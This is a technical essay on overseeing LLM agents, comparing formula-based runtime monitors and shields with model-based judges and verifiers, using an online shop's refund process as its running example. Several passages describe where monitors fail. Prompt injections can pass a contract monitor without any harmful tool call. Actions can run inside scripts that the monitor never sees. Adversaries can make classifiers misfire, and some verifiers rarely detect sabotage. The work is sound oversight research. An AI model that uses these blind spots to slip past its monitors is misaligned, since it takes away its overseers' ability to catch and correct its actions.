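Suppose the shop rejects a return and wants the customer to receive a correct explanation. A formula over tool names, amounts and the order of calls can require an email after the rejection, but it cannot check whether the email gives the right reason, because that depends on what the sentences mean. Developers of model-based judges argue that many goals and rules are like this one, so a language model has to read the run and decide whether they were met. Other developers train a predictor on past runs to estimate how likely a violation is.

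### What a contract monitor misses

Some of the evidence for this view comes from people who build formula-based monitors. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, their contract-based shield, on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe runs and missed about 39. Xiao and colleagues describe the missed runs as semantic rather than procedural, and say that a deterministic check on tool calls cannot decide such cases.

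Their test on recorded prompt injections from the AgentDojo benchmark supports the same conclusion. Of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no harmful tool call. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, so the monitor had no suspicious target to flag. For example, a refund to a genuine customer's account looks the same in the trace whether the customer requested it or a hidden instruction triggered it.

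These figures are credible because they count against the method of the researchers who reported them, but they don't show that a model would do better overall. On R-Judge, ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for human judges. Only AgentAuditor, which gives a Gemini 2 judge access to a memory of earlier cases, scored higher. ContrAgent had some advantage on this benchmark because Xiao and colleagues derived its contracts from R-Judge's list of risk types.

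### How many translations keep their meaning

Even when a formula could express a rule, someone has to write the formula, which Dantas and colleagues call the bottleneck of the whole field. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, the planning language described earlier, preserved the original meaning.

Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). A planning problem in PDDL has a domain file, which lists the possible actions, and a problem file, with the starting state and the goal. Zuo and colleagues gave each model the domain file and an English description, and asked it to write the problem file. The tasks came from three puzzle domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles.

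Many different files can describe the same problem, so the benchmark's software compares them as graphs instead of text. Before building the graphs, it adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, so that leaving out something obvious doesn't count as an error. It then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

GPT-4o, without any examples or extra training, produced these results:

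- 96.1% of its files had valid syntax.
- 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve.
- 24.8% described the right problem.

The 34.2% is the result for a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data. Because the two models were tested under different conditions, the figures don't mark the limits of how well language models can translate.

The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is the most worrying result. In roughly seven out of ten cases, a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem without reporting an error. Similarly, if a model translated the shop's goal as "refund call made" instead of "money back", every plan that called the payment service would pass.

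The evidence has limits, however. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the domain file did not use, probably because similar files in their training data used them. Correctness rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored the extra types. The models also date from 2024, and none of the tasks involved a temporal rule. Dantas and colleagues found that leading models get temporal-logic syntax right more than 90% of the time, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

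The argument is also weaker against a small, fixed set of rules. The shop writes its five formulas once, so several people can review them before the first refund, but it could not review a new translation for every task.

### Checking many criteria at once

A model judge can read rules in plain language, but an agent may have to follow hundreds of them. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that New York City's chatbot for businesses was subject to more than 2,000 rules. Having the judge check each rule separately would be slow, and a single overall verdict would not show which rule the agent had broken.

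The Verifier Foundation Model (VFM) takes the agent's context, its proposed reply or action, and a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" For each question, it returns probabilities for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Asking whether the response complies with all securities regulations is too broad, so someone has to split it into narrower questions first.

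The VFM processes the context once and reuses the result for every question. Each question can access the context but not the other questions, so adding or reordering questions doesn't change any verdict. A small classifier reads each answer directly, which saves the time a judge would spend writing it out. On a single H100 GPU, the 4-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 questions against a context of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds, compared with an estimated 6.8 seconds for a conventional judge of the same size.

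Pitis and colleagues trained the VFM on about 394,000 examples labelled by other models, then fine-tuned it for each benchmark. On a synthetic set of rules from three regulations, it reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning. On rules from two regulations absent from the fine-tuning data, the VFM reached 77.7% and GPT-5.4 reached 75.5%.

DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with about 14 rules each, tests whether a verifier can detect that any rule has been broken. The VFM reached an F1 score of 0.885, and a larger judge, Gemma 4 26B, reached 0.922. Combining them gave the best score, 0.946. In that setup, the VFM picked the three rules most likely to have been broken, and Gemma checked those three.

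This approach still requires some translation. For DynaBench, GPT-5.4 rewrote each rule as one or more simple questions. When Gemma received these questions instead of the original rules, its score fell from 0.922 to 0.807. The rewriting may have lost part of the meaning, or the larger number of questions may have given Gemma more chances to raise a false alarm. With 1,000 questions, a 1% false-alarm rate per question would produce about ten false alarms per reply.

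Missed violations are a more serious problem. On 50 real telephone calls about insurance benefits, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models answered 83% to 87% of the questions correctly but missed 19% to 26% of the actual violations. Their confidence was usually high on these misses, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would catch few of them. Pitis and colleagues conclude that such a verifier suits monitoring and escalation better than enforcement on its own.

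### Verifiers that inspect the result

The VFM judges only what the trace contains, so if the payment service reports "success" but the transfer never leaves the bank, the VFM will probably judge the transfer complete.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, give the judge tools to look for itself. Their system checks agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it works in two stages after the agent has finished:

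1. A language model receives the task, the first screenshot and the list of actions, and writes two checklists, one for completing the task and one for safety. It has no tools at this stage, and it doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which may contain false claims of success.
2. A second call to the model works through the checklists. It can run commands, open files, operate the screen and retrieve old screenshots, for up to 20 turns. It then gives a verdict on completion and another on safety.

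In one case, the agent had changed file permissions, but the screenshots did not show which files. SCOUT searched the system and found that hidden databases of credentials had become readable by every user.

Chen and colleagues compared SCOUT with five other verifiers on AutoElicit-Bench, where harmless instructions can lead to harmful side effects. All six used GPT-5.6 Terra in the results below. The safety F1 score treats "unsafe" as the positive class.

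| Verifier | Evidence | Completion F1 | Safety F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | last screenshot | 43.5% | 11.1% |
| DistRL | not all screenshots | 40.0% | 17.6% |
| ZeroGUI | all screenshots | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| IRA | tools | 68.6% | 38.9% |
| VAGEN | tools | 68.7% | 29.4% |
| SCOUT | checklists, then tools | 74.5% | 75.4% |

Tools improved the verdicts on completion, but IRA and VAGEN did much worse on safety than ZeroGUI, which has no tools. The two systems with tools were designed to check completion, and Chen and colleagues argue that they investigate without first working out what could go wrong. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they told SCOUT to write its checklists and investigate within a single prompt, its reasoning about the checklists fell from an average of 1,642 tokens to 204, and its safety score fell from 75.4% to 53.1%.

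The comparison is not exact, because each verifier with tools judged fresh runs of the agent, while the others judged a fixed set. SCOUT was also weaker at detecting sabotage, since it tended to rely on the outcome without examining what the agent had been trying to do. The correct answers for completion came from scripts that people had written for each task. Such a script is the better check where one exists, but SCOUT can also examine tasks that have no script.

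For the shop, a script to check for a refund is easy to write, because refunds appear in the bank's records. SCOUT would be more useful for checking whether a rejection letter gives the right reason, because it could compare the letter with the order and the return policy.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

SCOUT reports harm after it has happened. ProbGuard, a system from 2025, instead estimates the risk during the run. Dantas and colleagues describe its core as a discrete-time Markov chain learned from the agent's execution traces. Such a chain is a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. The risk in a state *s* is the average of the risks in the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is:

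risk(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × risk(s′)

The sum runs over all next states *s′*. The risk is 1 in a state where the agent has broken a rule and 0 in a state from which it can no longer break one.

For example, suppose the shop's agent promised a refund before getting approval in 5% of past runs, and supervisors then rejected 30% of those returns, which left the agent unable to keep both rules. If nothing else can go wrong, the risk is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, at the start of a run and 30% once the agent has sent the promise. A monitor with a threshold of 10% would warn the shop at that point, before the supervisor replied.

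A shield based on the winning region would also block the promise, but even if supervisors almost never rejected a return. The predictor accounts for how often they do. If they rejected 1% of returns, it would allow the promise, and about one promise in a hundred would end in a violation.

In tests on self-driving cars, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%.

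ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough traces its estimates are very likely to be close to the true values. The guarantee holds only while the agent behaves as it did in those traces. If the shop switched to a new language model, or a new kind of fraud appeared, the old probabilities could be wrong and the shop would have to collect new runs.

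### Variation, shared errors and delay

Supporters of formulas object that a judge can give different verdicts on the same run. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their SOPBench experiment three times, ContrAgent's results in each domain varied by at most 0.4 percentage points, while those of methods that relied on a model's judgement varied by 2 to 4 points. A shop that has to justify a blocked refund in an audit needs to be able to reproduce the verdict. The objection applies less to a classifier like the VFM, which doesn't generate its answer by sampling text, although a classifier can still repeat the same mistake every time.

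A judge may also share the agent's errors. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise it. They cite a study in which judges of robot plans reached up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but rate that study at high risk of bias.

An experiment with SCOUT suggests that shared errors limit judges but don't make them useless. Chen and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both agent and verifier. Whenever SCOUT judged a run unsafe, they added its explanation to the agent's instructions, reset the computer and let the agent try again. The share of runs that ended unsafely fell from 30.2% to 17.2%. The shop could do this with a test copy of its systems, but it cannot reset a real bank transfer. In a preliminary version without resets, SCOUT checked each action in advance and blocked those it judged unsafe, and 19.8%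 of runs ended unsafely.

Judging also takes time. On SOPBench, a second model that checked every call added a median of 1.34 seconds per task, ten times as much as ContrAgent added, and it blocked many permitted actions. A delay of a second or two makes no difference to a refund with a 72-hour deadline, but it would matter more to a self-driving car or an agent that makes thousands of calls.

### Rules in the vocabulary of the run

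*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches: it starts from rules in plain language but uses a solver to reach the verdict. It monitors agents that use skills, packages of instructions, scripts and tools that often come with written conditions of use.

A condition such as "validate every intermediate result before using it" names no particular tool or file. What it refers to depends on the run. VIGIL therefore looks at the run before it writes the formula:

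1. It converts the raw tool calls into events with named arguments and results, and lists the actions and values that occurred.
2. It translates the written conditions into formulas that use only this vocabulary.
3. It passes the recorded facts and each formula to an SMT solver. If they contradict each other, the run has broken the rule, and the solver's output identifies the call responsible.

In Li and colleagues' main example, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. One skill estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to mark moving objects. The agent never validates the estimate. It does validate the final output, which passes, so every call looks correct by itself. The rule is:

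□(needs validation(x) ∧ use(x) → ◇⁻ validated(x))

Here ◇⁻ means "at some earlier moment". VIGIL replaces *x* with the actual motion estimate and finds no earlier event that validated it. Checking a different file does not satisfy the formula.

The shop could use this for a rule that the agent must check an account before paying into it. If a formula only required some account check before the refund, the agent could satisfy it by checking the account on the order and then paying into a different one from a later email. VIGIL would require the agent to have checked the account that received the money.

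On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 15.8 points higher than the strongest competing method's. In 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it found 34 confirmed violations. One exposed a defect in NVIDIA's specifications, which the maintainer acknowledged.

The solver decides each query exactly, so most mistakes probably arise earlier, when VIGIL converts calls into events or conditions into formulas. Li and colleagues make this translation easier by tying it to things that exist in the run, but it can still introduce errors. They also assume that the record of tool calls is complete, so VIGIL can't detect anything that happens inside a script without a tool call. A rule about the tone or accuracy of a letter would still need a judge.

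### Bounding the risk when predicates are uncertain

Another way to combine the approaches is to use models to judge whether each predicate is true, then connect the results with logic. For example, a classifier could read a supervisor's email and estimate the probability that it contains an approval. The monitor then needs a way to use that probability where a formula expects "yes" or "no".

The simplest answer is to apply a cut-off to the classifier's probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its example, an agent is about to send an outside service data that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains confidential information and 0.25 that the second does. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both messages as harmless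 and lets the agent send the data.

If the two probabilities were independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 45%, if the second message is confidential only when the first is, or as high as 70%, if the two are never both confidential. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor computes the highest probability of a violation consistent with the available information, here 70%, and blocks the call if this exceeds a limit for the whole run. With a limit of 50%, it would block this call.

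They call the method sound because the true risk cannot exceed the bound if the inputs are correct. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's calculation for obstacles, which assumes independence, lacks this guarantee.

Finding the exact bound takes a lot of computation because *n* uncertain facts have 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead solve a smaller problem that tracks only the individual probabilities and how pairs of facts vary together. The result is never lower than the exact bound, so the simplification doesn't understate the risk, though it can cause unnecessary blocking when the result is higher.

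To get the inputs, an engineer runs each detector on examples with known answers and calculates an upper confidence limit for its failure rate. A detector with no failures in 300 trials would have a limit of about 1% at 95% confidence.

In tests with command-line agents, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. Long runs could still be difficult, because the bound grows with the number of messages involved. If an agent's message depends on 40 earlier ones, each with a 2% chance of being confidential, the bound is 80%, and the monitor would block the message at almost any reasonable limit. If those chances were independent, the figure would be about 55%. An engineer who knows they are independent can specify this in the monitor to get the lower figure.

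The guarantee also depends on an assumption that Solko-Breslin and colleagues leave others to check: that an attacker cannot make the detectors fail more often than they did in testing. The shop could reasonably rely on this for emails from its own supervisors. But customers can choose their words to mislead a classifier, so the failure rate on a fraudster's emails may be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary ones.

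## What prior proof can establish that a runtime check cannot

A monitor cannot determine whether some requirements hold, even with a complete record of the run so far. For example, suppose the shop dropped its 72-hour limit and promised only that every valid request eventually leads to a refund. No unfinished run can refute this promise, and none can confirm it while new requests can still arrive. An engineer with a description of the returns process may be able to prove or refute it before the first request.

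### Requirements that never get a verdict

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give a short proof that a monitor can never decide a promise of this form. The formula is □(r → ◇a), where *r* is a request and *a* an answer. Take the record of any run so far, whatever it contains, and continue it in two ways:

1. Answers follow forever, with no further requests. Every request now has an answer after it, so the formula is true.
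2. Requests follow forever, with no further answers. The last requests never get one, so the formula is false.

After any record, the run could continue in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it, so the verdict is still "undecided" after a million events. The same is true of every Achieve goal without a deadline.

A requirement is *monitorable* if a monitor has some prospect of reaching a final verdict on it. Under a definition that Pnueli and Zaks proposed in 2006, this depends on whether some continuation of the run so far would settle whether the requirement is met. Bauer and colleagues follow this definition and call a requirement monitorable if such a continuation exists after every possible beginning of a run. Under a weaker definition, one finite record that settles the requirement is enough.

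The two definitions give different results for a rule such as "either the customer declines a reply in the first message, or every message eventually gets an answer". If the customer declines, the monitor can report "satisfied" at once, which is enough for the weaker definition. Otherwise, only the second half of the rule is left, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, note that engineers usually discard such requirements because the monitor may become unable to reach a verdict, and argue that partial checking is still possible. Here, the monitor would still give a verdict for customers who decline.

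*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a monitor must detect either every violation or every satisfaction. Suppose the agent must never pay a stranger and must eventually write to the customer. This requirement is monitorable under Bauer and colleagues' definition, because a payment to a stranger is always still possible and would settle the verdict. It is not monitorable under Amara and colleagues' definition, because no monitor would detect the violation if the agent never wrote. The requirement that every request gets an answer is not monitorable under any of the three definitions.

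Model checking can decide whether that promise holds because it works on a description of the whole system. As Bauer and colleagues explain, an endless run of a system with finitely many states must visit some state twice, and the system can then repeat the steps between those visits forever. The checker therefore looks for a loop that a run can enter with a request still open and repeat without ever answering it. If the description contains no such loop, every request gets an answer.

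Suppose the shop's agent asks a supervisor for approval, receives the reply "busy", and asks again. The checker finds this loop and reports that a customer may wait forever. A monitor's verdict would still be undecided after forty "busy" replies. The monitor cannot conclude from a repetition in the trace that the loop can continue, because it usually records only part of the system's state. Two moments that look identical in the trace may differ in the length of the supervisor's queue.

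To prove the promise, the shop has to assume that supervisors will eventually be free. This assumption itself has no time limit, so no monitor could show that it is false. The shop would be better off assuming that supervisors answer within an hour, which a monitor can check.

The language model causes a similar difficulty. AgentVerify assumes that the model can return any answer, so a checker will usually find a run in which the model looks up the same order again and again. The shop can exclude this loop by having ordinary code make the refund call after each approval. Otherwise it has to assume that the model will eventually make the call, and the proof holds only if that assumption is true.

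### What a deadline or the end of a session changes

A deadline makes the promise refutable, and Amara and colleagues give a way to see this from the formula. "Eventually P" is short for "true until P", and "always P" means that "not P" never occurs. Written with "until" (U) alone, the promise becomes:

¬(true U (r ∧ ¬(true U a)))

For a formula of any depth, Amara and colleagues prove that a monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. If each stands under an even number, a monitor can detect every satisfaction. In the promise, the outer "until" stands under one negation and the inner one under two, so neither guarantee applies. With a 72-hour limit on the answer, only the outer "until" counts, so a monitor can detect every violation.

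But the promise with a deadline is stricter than the original. An answer after 73 hours breaks it, though it would have satisfied the original. Proving the stricter promise therefore also proves the original, but a violation of the stricter one leaves open whether the original will be kept. The shop also has to choose the deadline. If it allows 30 days, a request lost on the first morning goes unnoticed for a month, and if it allows two hours, the monitor will raise alarms about customers who would have been happy to wait until the next day.

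The end of a session can also determine whether a guarantee was met, as it does for the requirement that a confirmation email follow every refund. Xiao and colleagues prove that the verdict during the run matches the verdict afterwards if the guarantee is a safety property and the contract's assumption held. The two verdicts can differ for a guarantee such as the confirmation email, so an audit may fail an agent that the shield never had grounds to block.

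Amjad and colleagues object to treating a finite record as a complete run when observation has stopped but the system continues. Whether this matters depends on the goal. The agent cannot send a confirmation email after its session has closed, so the end of the session is a fair deadline for the email. Refunds take a day or two to arrive, so the same deadline would mark almost all of them as failures. An operator could also change the verdicts by closing sessions earlier.

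### What a monitor can enforce

Even when a monitor can detect a violation, it may be unable to prevent it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studies monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run by itself.
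2. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. The monitor has to stop a forbidden run after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run needs a definite point of breach.

A rule that a refund must follow every approval fails the second condition, because a run that breaks the rule by ending right after an approval would satisfy it if a refund were added. To be certain of preventing a violation, a halting monitor would have to stop the approval itself. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

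The first condition excludes rules about what a message reveals. Suppose the shop keeps a list of suspected fraudsters and doesn't want its letters to reveal who is on it. A letter announcing five more days of checks is harmless if every customer sometimes gets one, but it reveals the suspicion if only listed customers do. Whether it leaks depends on what letter the same customer would have received if she were not on the list, in a run that never took place. A proof can cover both runs, for example by showing that the code that writes the letters never uses the list. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule. For example, the shop could forbid all letters once the agent has read the list, but this would also block harmless ones.

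A halting monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't help, because time keeps passing. The shop's second subgoal, a refund call within an hour of approval, has the same problem, because halting the agent after 50 minutes would only guarantee that the call never comes. If the limit were ten tool calls instead of an hour, the monitor could enforce the rule by halting the agent before the eleventh, but the customer would still not get the refund.

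A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, describe *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold actions back while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence satisfies the policy. The paper compares this to a database transaction, where a set of changes takes effect together or not at all.

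For example, the shop may require an entry in its accounts after every refund. When the agent issues a refund, the monitor holds the call until the agent makes the entry, then releases both. If the agent never makes the entry, the refund never goes through. A halting monitor could not enforce this rule, because it would have to allow or block the refund at the time of the call, when there is no way to tell whether the entry will follow.

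Ligatti and colleagues require that the monitor's output always obey the rule and that runs which already obey it pass through unchanged. They prove that edit automata can do this for infinite renewal properties, under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to points where the run so far is valid. They also require that the empty run be valid and that a program can decide whether any given finite run is valid. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

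Refunds handled one at a time fit the definition, because each accounts entry restores order. Overlapping refunds may not. Consider this sequence, continued without end:

refund 1, refund 2, entry 1, refund 3, entry 2, refund 4, entry 3, …

Every refund eventually gets its entry, but at every moment at least one entry is missing. A monitor that waited until no entry was missing would hold back all the refunds forever. The shop could avoid this by treating each order as a separate transaction, provided that the sequence of different customers' calls doesn't matter.

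Many tool calls do not allow such a delay. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor cannot hold the email back until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The same problem affects most agents, because the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last. If the monitor reported a refund as complete before sending it, it would have to invent a transaction number, and the agent might quote that number in a letter to the customer. If the bank then rejected the real call, the letter would confirm a refund that was never made.

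When a call is irreversible and the agent needs its result, the monitor can therefore do little more than allow or block it. Delay works better with tools that support it, such as an email program that saves drafts or a payment service that lets the shop cancel a scheduled transfer. But any delay uses up part of the hour that subgoal 2 allows.

A monitor that can insert actions can help meet deadlines. If the agent has not issued an approved refund after 55 minutes, this monitor could make the call itself, while a monitor that can only halt the agent could not. But Ligatti and colleagues note that monitors cannot insert every action, such as one that requires a secret key they lack. The shop's monitor also cannot insert a supervisor's decision or a payment by the bank. No monitor on the agent's calls can enforce the parent goal, because someone else takes the last step.

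The refund proof doesn't make the bank pay either, since it only assumes that the bank meets its limit. But Schneider observes that a program needs no runtime enforcement if someone has proved that it obeys the policy. Nobody can yet prove this for a large language model. The shop could prove it for its payment tool, though, if the tool's own code checked for an approval before paying. The shop would then need no separate shield for that rule, as long as every refund went through the tool and the approval records were correct.

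### Correct blocks that leave no way to the goal

A shield can apply every rule correctly and still leave the agent with no way to finish its task. Suppose the shop allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase, a common precaution against fraud, and a customer with a valid return has since closed that card.

| Agent's attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | the bank declines it because the card is closed |
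| Refund to the customer's new card | the shield blocks it |
| Transfer to her bank account | the shield blocks it |
| Store credit | the shield blocks it |

Each block is correct, and the agent has broken no rule. The rule gives no warning because, on Schneider's analysis, forbidding more runs can never violate a safety property. Even a shield that blocked every call would therefore satisfy the rule.

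Shields that check possible continuations also fail to detect the problem. Kamath and colleagues' solver looks for a continuation that satisfies the rules, while Xiao and colleagues' shield blocks a call only if every finite continuation would violate a contract. Both would accept a continuation in which the agent issues another refund to the original card and the money arrives. The rules don't exclude it because no formula connects the predicates "card closed" and "money back".

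This differs from the earlier case, in which the customer unsubscribed before the agent could send a required email and the rules became contradictory. Amjad and colleagues prove that formula progression, given a sufficiently powerful simplifier, detects every verdict that the trace already determines. A better simplifier would therefore help with the email but not with the closed card, because the formulas about the card do not contradict each other.

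What the shield lacks is information about the tools. An analyst can supply it with a small model:

- A card is either open or closed, and a closed card never reopens.
- An approved refund to an open card leads to money back.
- A refund to a closed card leads to an error message and changes nothing else.

Software can then work backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of states in which the customer has her money, and adds every state from which a permitted action or a supervisor's decision leads to a state already in the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add.

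The state "approved, card open" enters the set in the first round because a refund call leads from it to the goal. "Awaiting approval, card open" enters in the second because the supervisor may approve. No state with a closed card and an unpaid refund ever enters, so all such states are dead ends, whatever the supervisor does. This set contains the states from which the agent can still reach the goal, whereas the winning region described earlier contains those from which it can always avoid breaking a rule. The state of the customer with the closed card is in the winning region but not in this set.

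The analysis finds these states before the agent handles any returns, so the shop can fix its policy in time. It might allow a transfer to an account in the customer's name after a supervisor has checked her identity. The set would then include the states with a closed card. Without the analysis, a monitor for the parent goal would report the failure only 72 hours after the customer's request.

The shop could also run the same analysis during a session, as soon as the bank reports that a card is closed. The analysis improves on an ordinary shield mainly because it uses a model of the tools, which most current shields lack. Running it beforehand also lets the shop change the policy before anyone gets stuck. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitoring for language-model agents cover only single steps or short horizons.

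They also warn that a verifier's model may be inaccurate. In the closed-card example, if the bank forwards refunds from closed cards to their replacements but the model omits this, the analysis will report a dead end where the refund would have gone through. If the model contains only open cards because the analyst never thought of closed ones, the analysis will find no dead ends.

### Faults too rare to observe

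Monitoring covers only the runs that take place. Bauer and colleagues compare it to testing in this respect, since both usually leave most possible runs unexamined. If a fault occurs in 1 run in 1,000, the probability that it doesn't occur in any of 1,000 independent runs is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of shops with this fault would therefore have a clean record after 1,000 returns. A shop would need about 3,000 returns, or seven and a half months at 400 a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With 95% confidence, a clean record of 1,000 returns shows only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000.

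A missing subgoal can cause just such a fault. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards and replaces its second subgoal with two new ones:

- Approval of an order paid entirely by bank card leads to a card refund within 1 hour.
- Approval of an order paid entirely by gift card leads to new credit within 1 hour.

About 1 in 1,000 returned orders was paid for partly with each payment method, and neither subgoal applies to such an order. If the agent approves the return and then does nothing, the monitors for the two subgoals report no violation. A monitor for the parent goal reports one only after 72 hours, when the customer's refund is already late.

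Attempting the proof exposes the gap. To get from the approval to the refund, the proof has to consider the two kinds of order separately, so it needs the premise that every order is of one kind or the other. The shop has no such premise. A SAT solver, used as in the FAUST tool, could return a mixed order as a counterexample, whether such orders are 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

The figure of 0.37 also holds only if the runs are independent. Customers who receive gift cards at Christmas will probably spend them in January, so mixed orders may come in clusters. A thousand autumn returns without a failure would then be much weaker evidence than the calculation implies. A proof doesn't draw on a sample of runs, so clusters don't affect it.

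A proof depends on the list of payment methods in the model. Once the shop has added a subgoal for mixed orders, it can prove that every approved return leads to a refund, provided that customers pay only by bank card, gift card or both. If the shop later lets customers pay by instalments through a lender, the proof no longer covers all of its orders.

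## What a runtime check can detect that prior proof cannot

A proof stays valid when its premises stop being true. If the bank's computers are down, for example, the refund proof is still correct, but nobody gets a refund. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about safety proofs for computer-controlled machines, which cover the real machine only as far as the mathematical model is adequate.

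### A false assumption, with 22 hours to spare

Suppose the supervisor and the agent both use the full time they are allowed. The supervisor approves the refund at hour 1, the agent makes the refund call at hour 2, and the bank then loses the transfer. The domain assumption gives the bank 48 hours from the call, so the assumption fails just after hour 50. The parent goal fails just after hour 72. A monitor on the assumption therefore gives the shop 22 hours to find a remedy before the parent goal fails, which is when a monitor on that goal would first detect the problem.

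These 22 hours are also the slack in the proof. If the three steps have time limits *a*, *b* and *c*, and the parent goal has a limit of *D*, the warning time is at least *D* − (*a* + *b* + *c*). It is longer when the agent makes the call early.

This gives the shop a reason to keep its assumption strict. If the bank had 70 hours, the proof would still hold, but the alarm would come at hour 72, when the goal also fails. However, a stricter assumption causes more unnecessary alarms.

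The shop can also get an earlier alarm by applying the milestone pattern to the assumption itself. Suppose the bank normally confirms within 6 hours that it has accepted a transfer, and pays out within 42 hours of accepting it. The total is still 48 hours, so the rest of the proof doesn't change.

| What the shop monitors | Fails just after | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accepts the transfer within 6 hours of the call | hour 8 | 64 hours |
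| Money arrives within 48 hours of the call | hour 50 | 22 hours |
| Money arrives within 72 hours of the request | hour 72 | none |

The proof guarantees that an alarm comes before the goal fails. A refund can be late only if a subgoal or the assumption has failed, and each of these has a deadline no later than hour 50. If the decomposition has a gap, the goal may fail without an earlier alarm. In the gift-card example, no subgoal applied to the mixed orders, so the shop got no warning before hour 72.

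Tuan and Sanyal (2026) object in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that monitoring after deployment intervenes only after harm. That is true of a monitor that checks the parent goal, but one that checks the premises can intervene before harm occurs.

### Observing the money

To raise the alarm at hour 50 correctly, the monitor needs a record of whether the money arrived. The agent's log of tool calls ends with the refund call at hour 2 and the payment service's reply. If the monitor treats the lack of a later entry as a missing payment, it will raise an alarm at hour 50 for every refund, including those that arrived the next morning. It will never raise one if it counts the reply "success" as a payment.

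The reply can also be false. Suppose a developer has left the refund tool connected to the payment service's test system, which accepts every call and returns a confirmation number but moves no money. The agent does everything correctly, and its log looks the same as it would for a real refund. The shop's bank statement would reveal the fault by showing that no money had left the account.

A bank statement is still indirect evidence, because it shows which transfers left the shop's account and which came back, but not whether the customer received the money. The shop could count a customer as refunded if the transfer has left and not come back, and ask a sample of customers whether the money arrived.

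Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, separates the recorded state of the world from its true state. His example is a telephone company's rule against restoring a line whose contract has ended. A checker can test whether the agent restored a line after reading a record that the contract had ended. But two runs can leave identical logs even though the contract has ended in only one of them, and a checker that reads only the log cannot judge both correctly.

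*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) likewise limits its monitor's assurance, which excludes changes in the world that the monitor cannot observe and actions that bypass the interface where it checks calls.

### Facts that change during the run

An agent's observation can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give the example of an agent that checks a colleague's calendar early in a conversation but doesn't schedule the meeting until much later. They argue that a monitor should record when the agent learned each fact and require a new check if the fact may have changed.

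The shop's agent might confirm that a customer's account is open, then wait 40 minutes for a supervisor. If the customer closes the account in the meantime, the refund will fail. The shop can limit this risk with a rule:

□(refund call → ◇⁻≤5min account confirmed open)

Here ◇⁻≤5min means "at some moment in the last five minutes". A shield can enforce this rule by blocking the refund call until the agent repeats the check. The account could still have closed within those five minutes, but that is much less likely than within 40 minutes.

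A proof can cover such changes if its model allows an account to close at any moment. An attempt to prove that every refund call succeeds would then fail. That failure would alert the shop to the general problem, but it wouldn't show which customers have closed their accounts today.

### Departures from the plan

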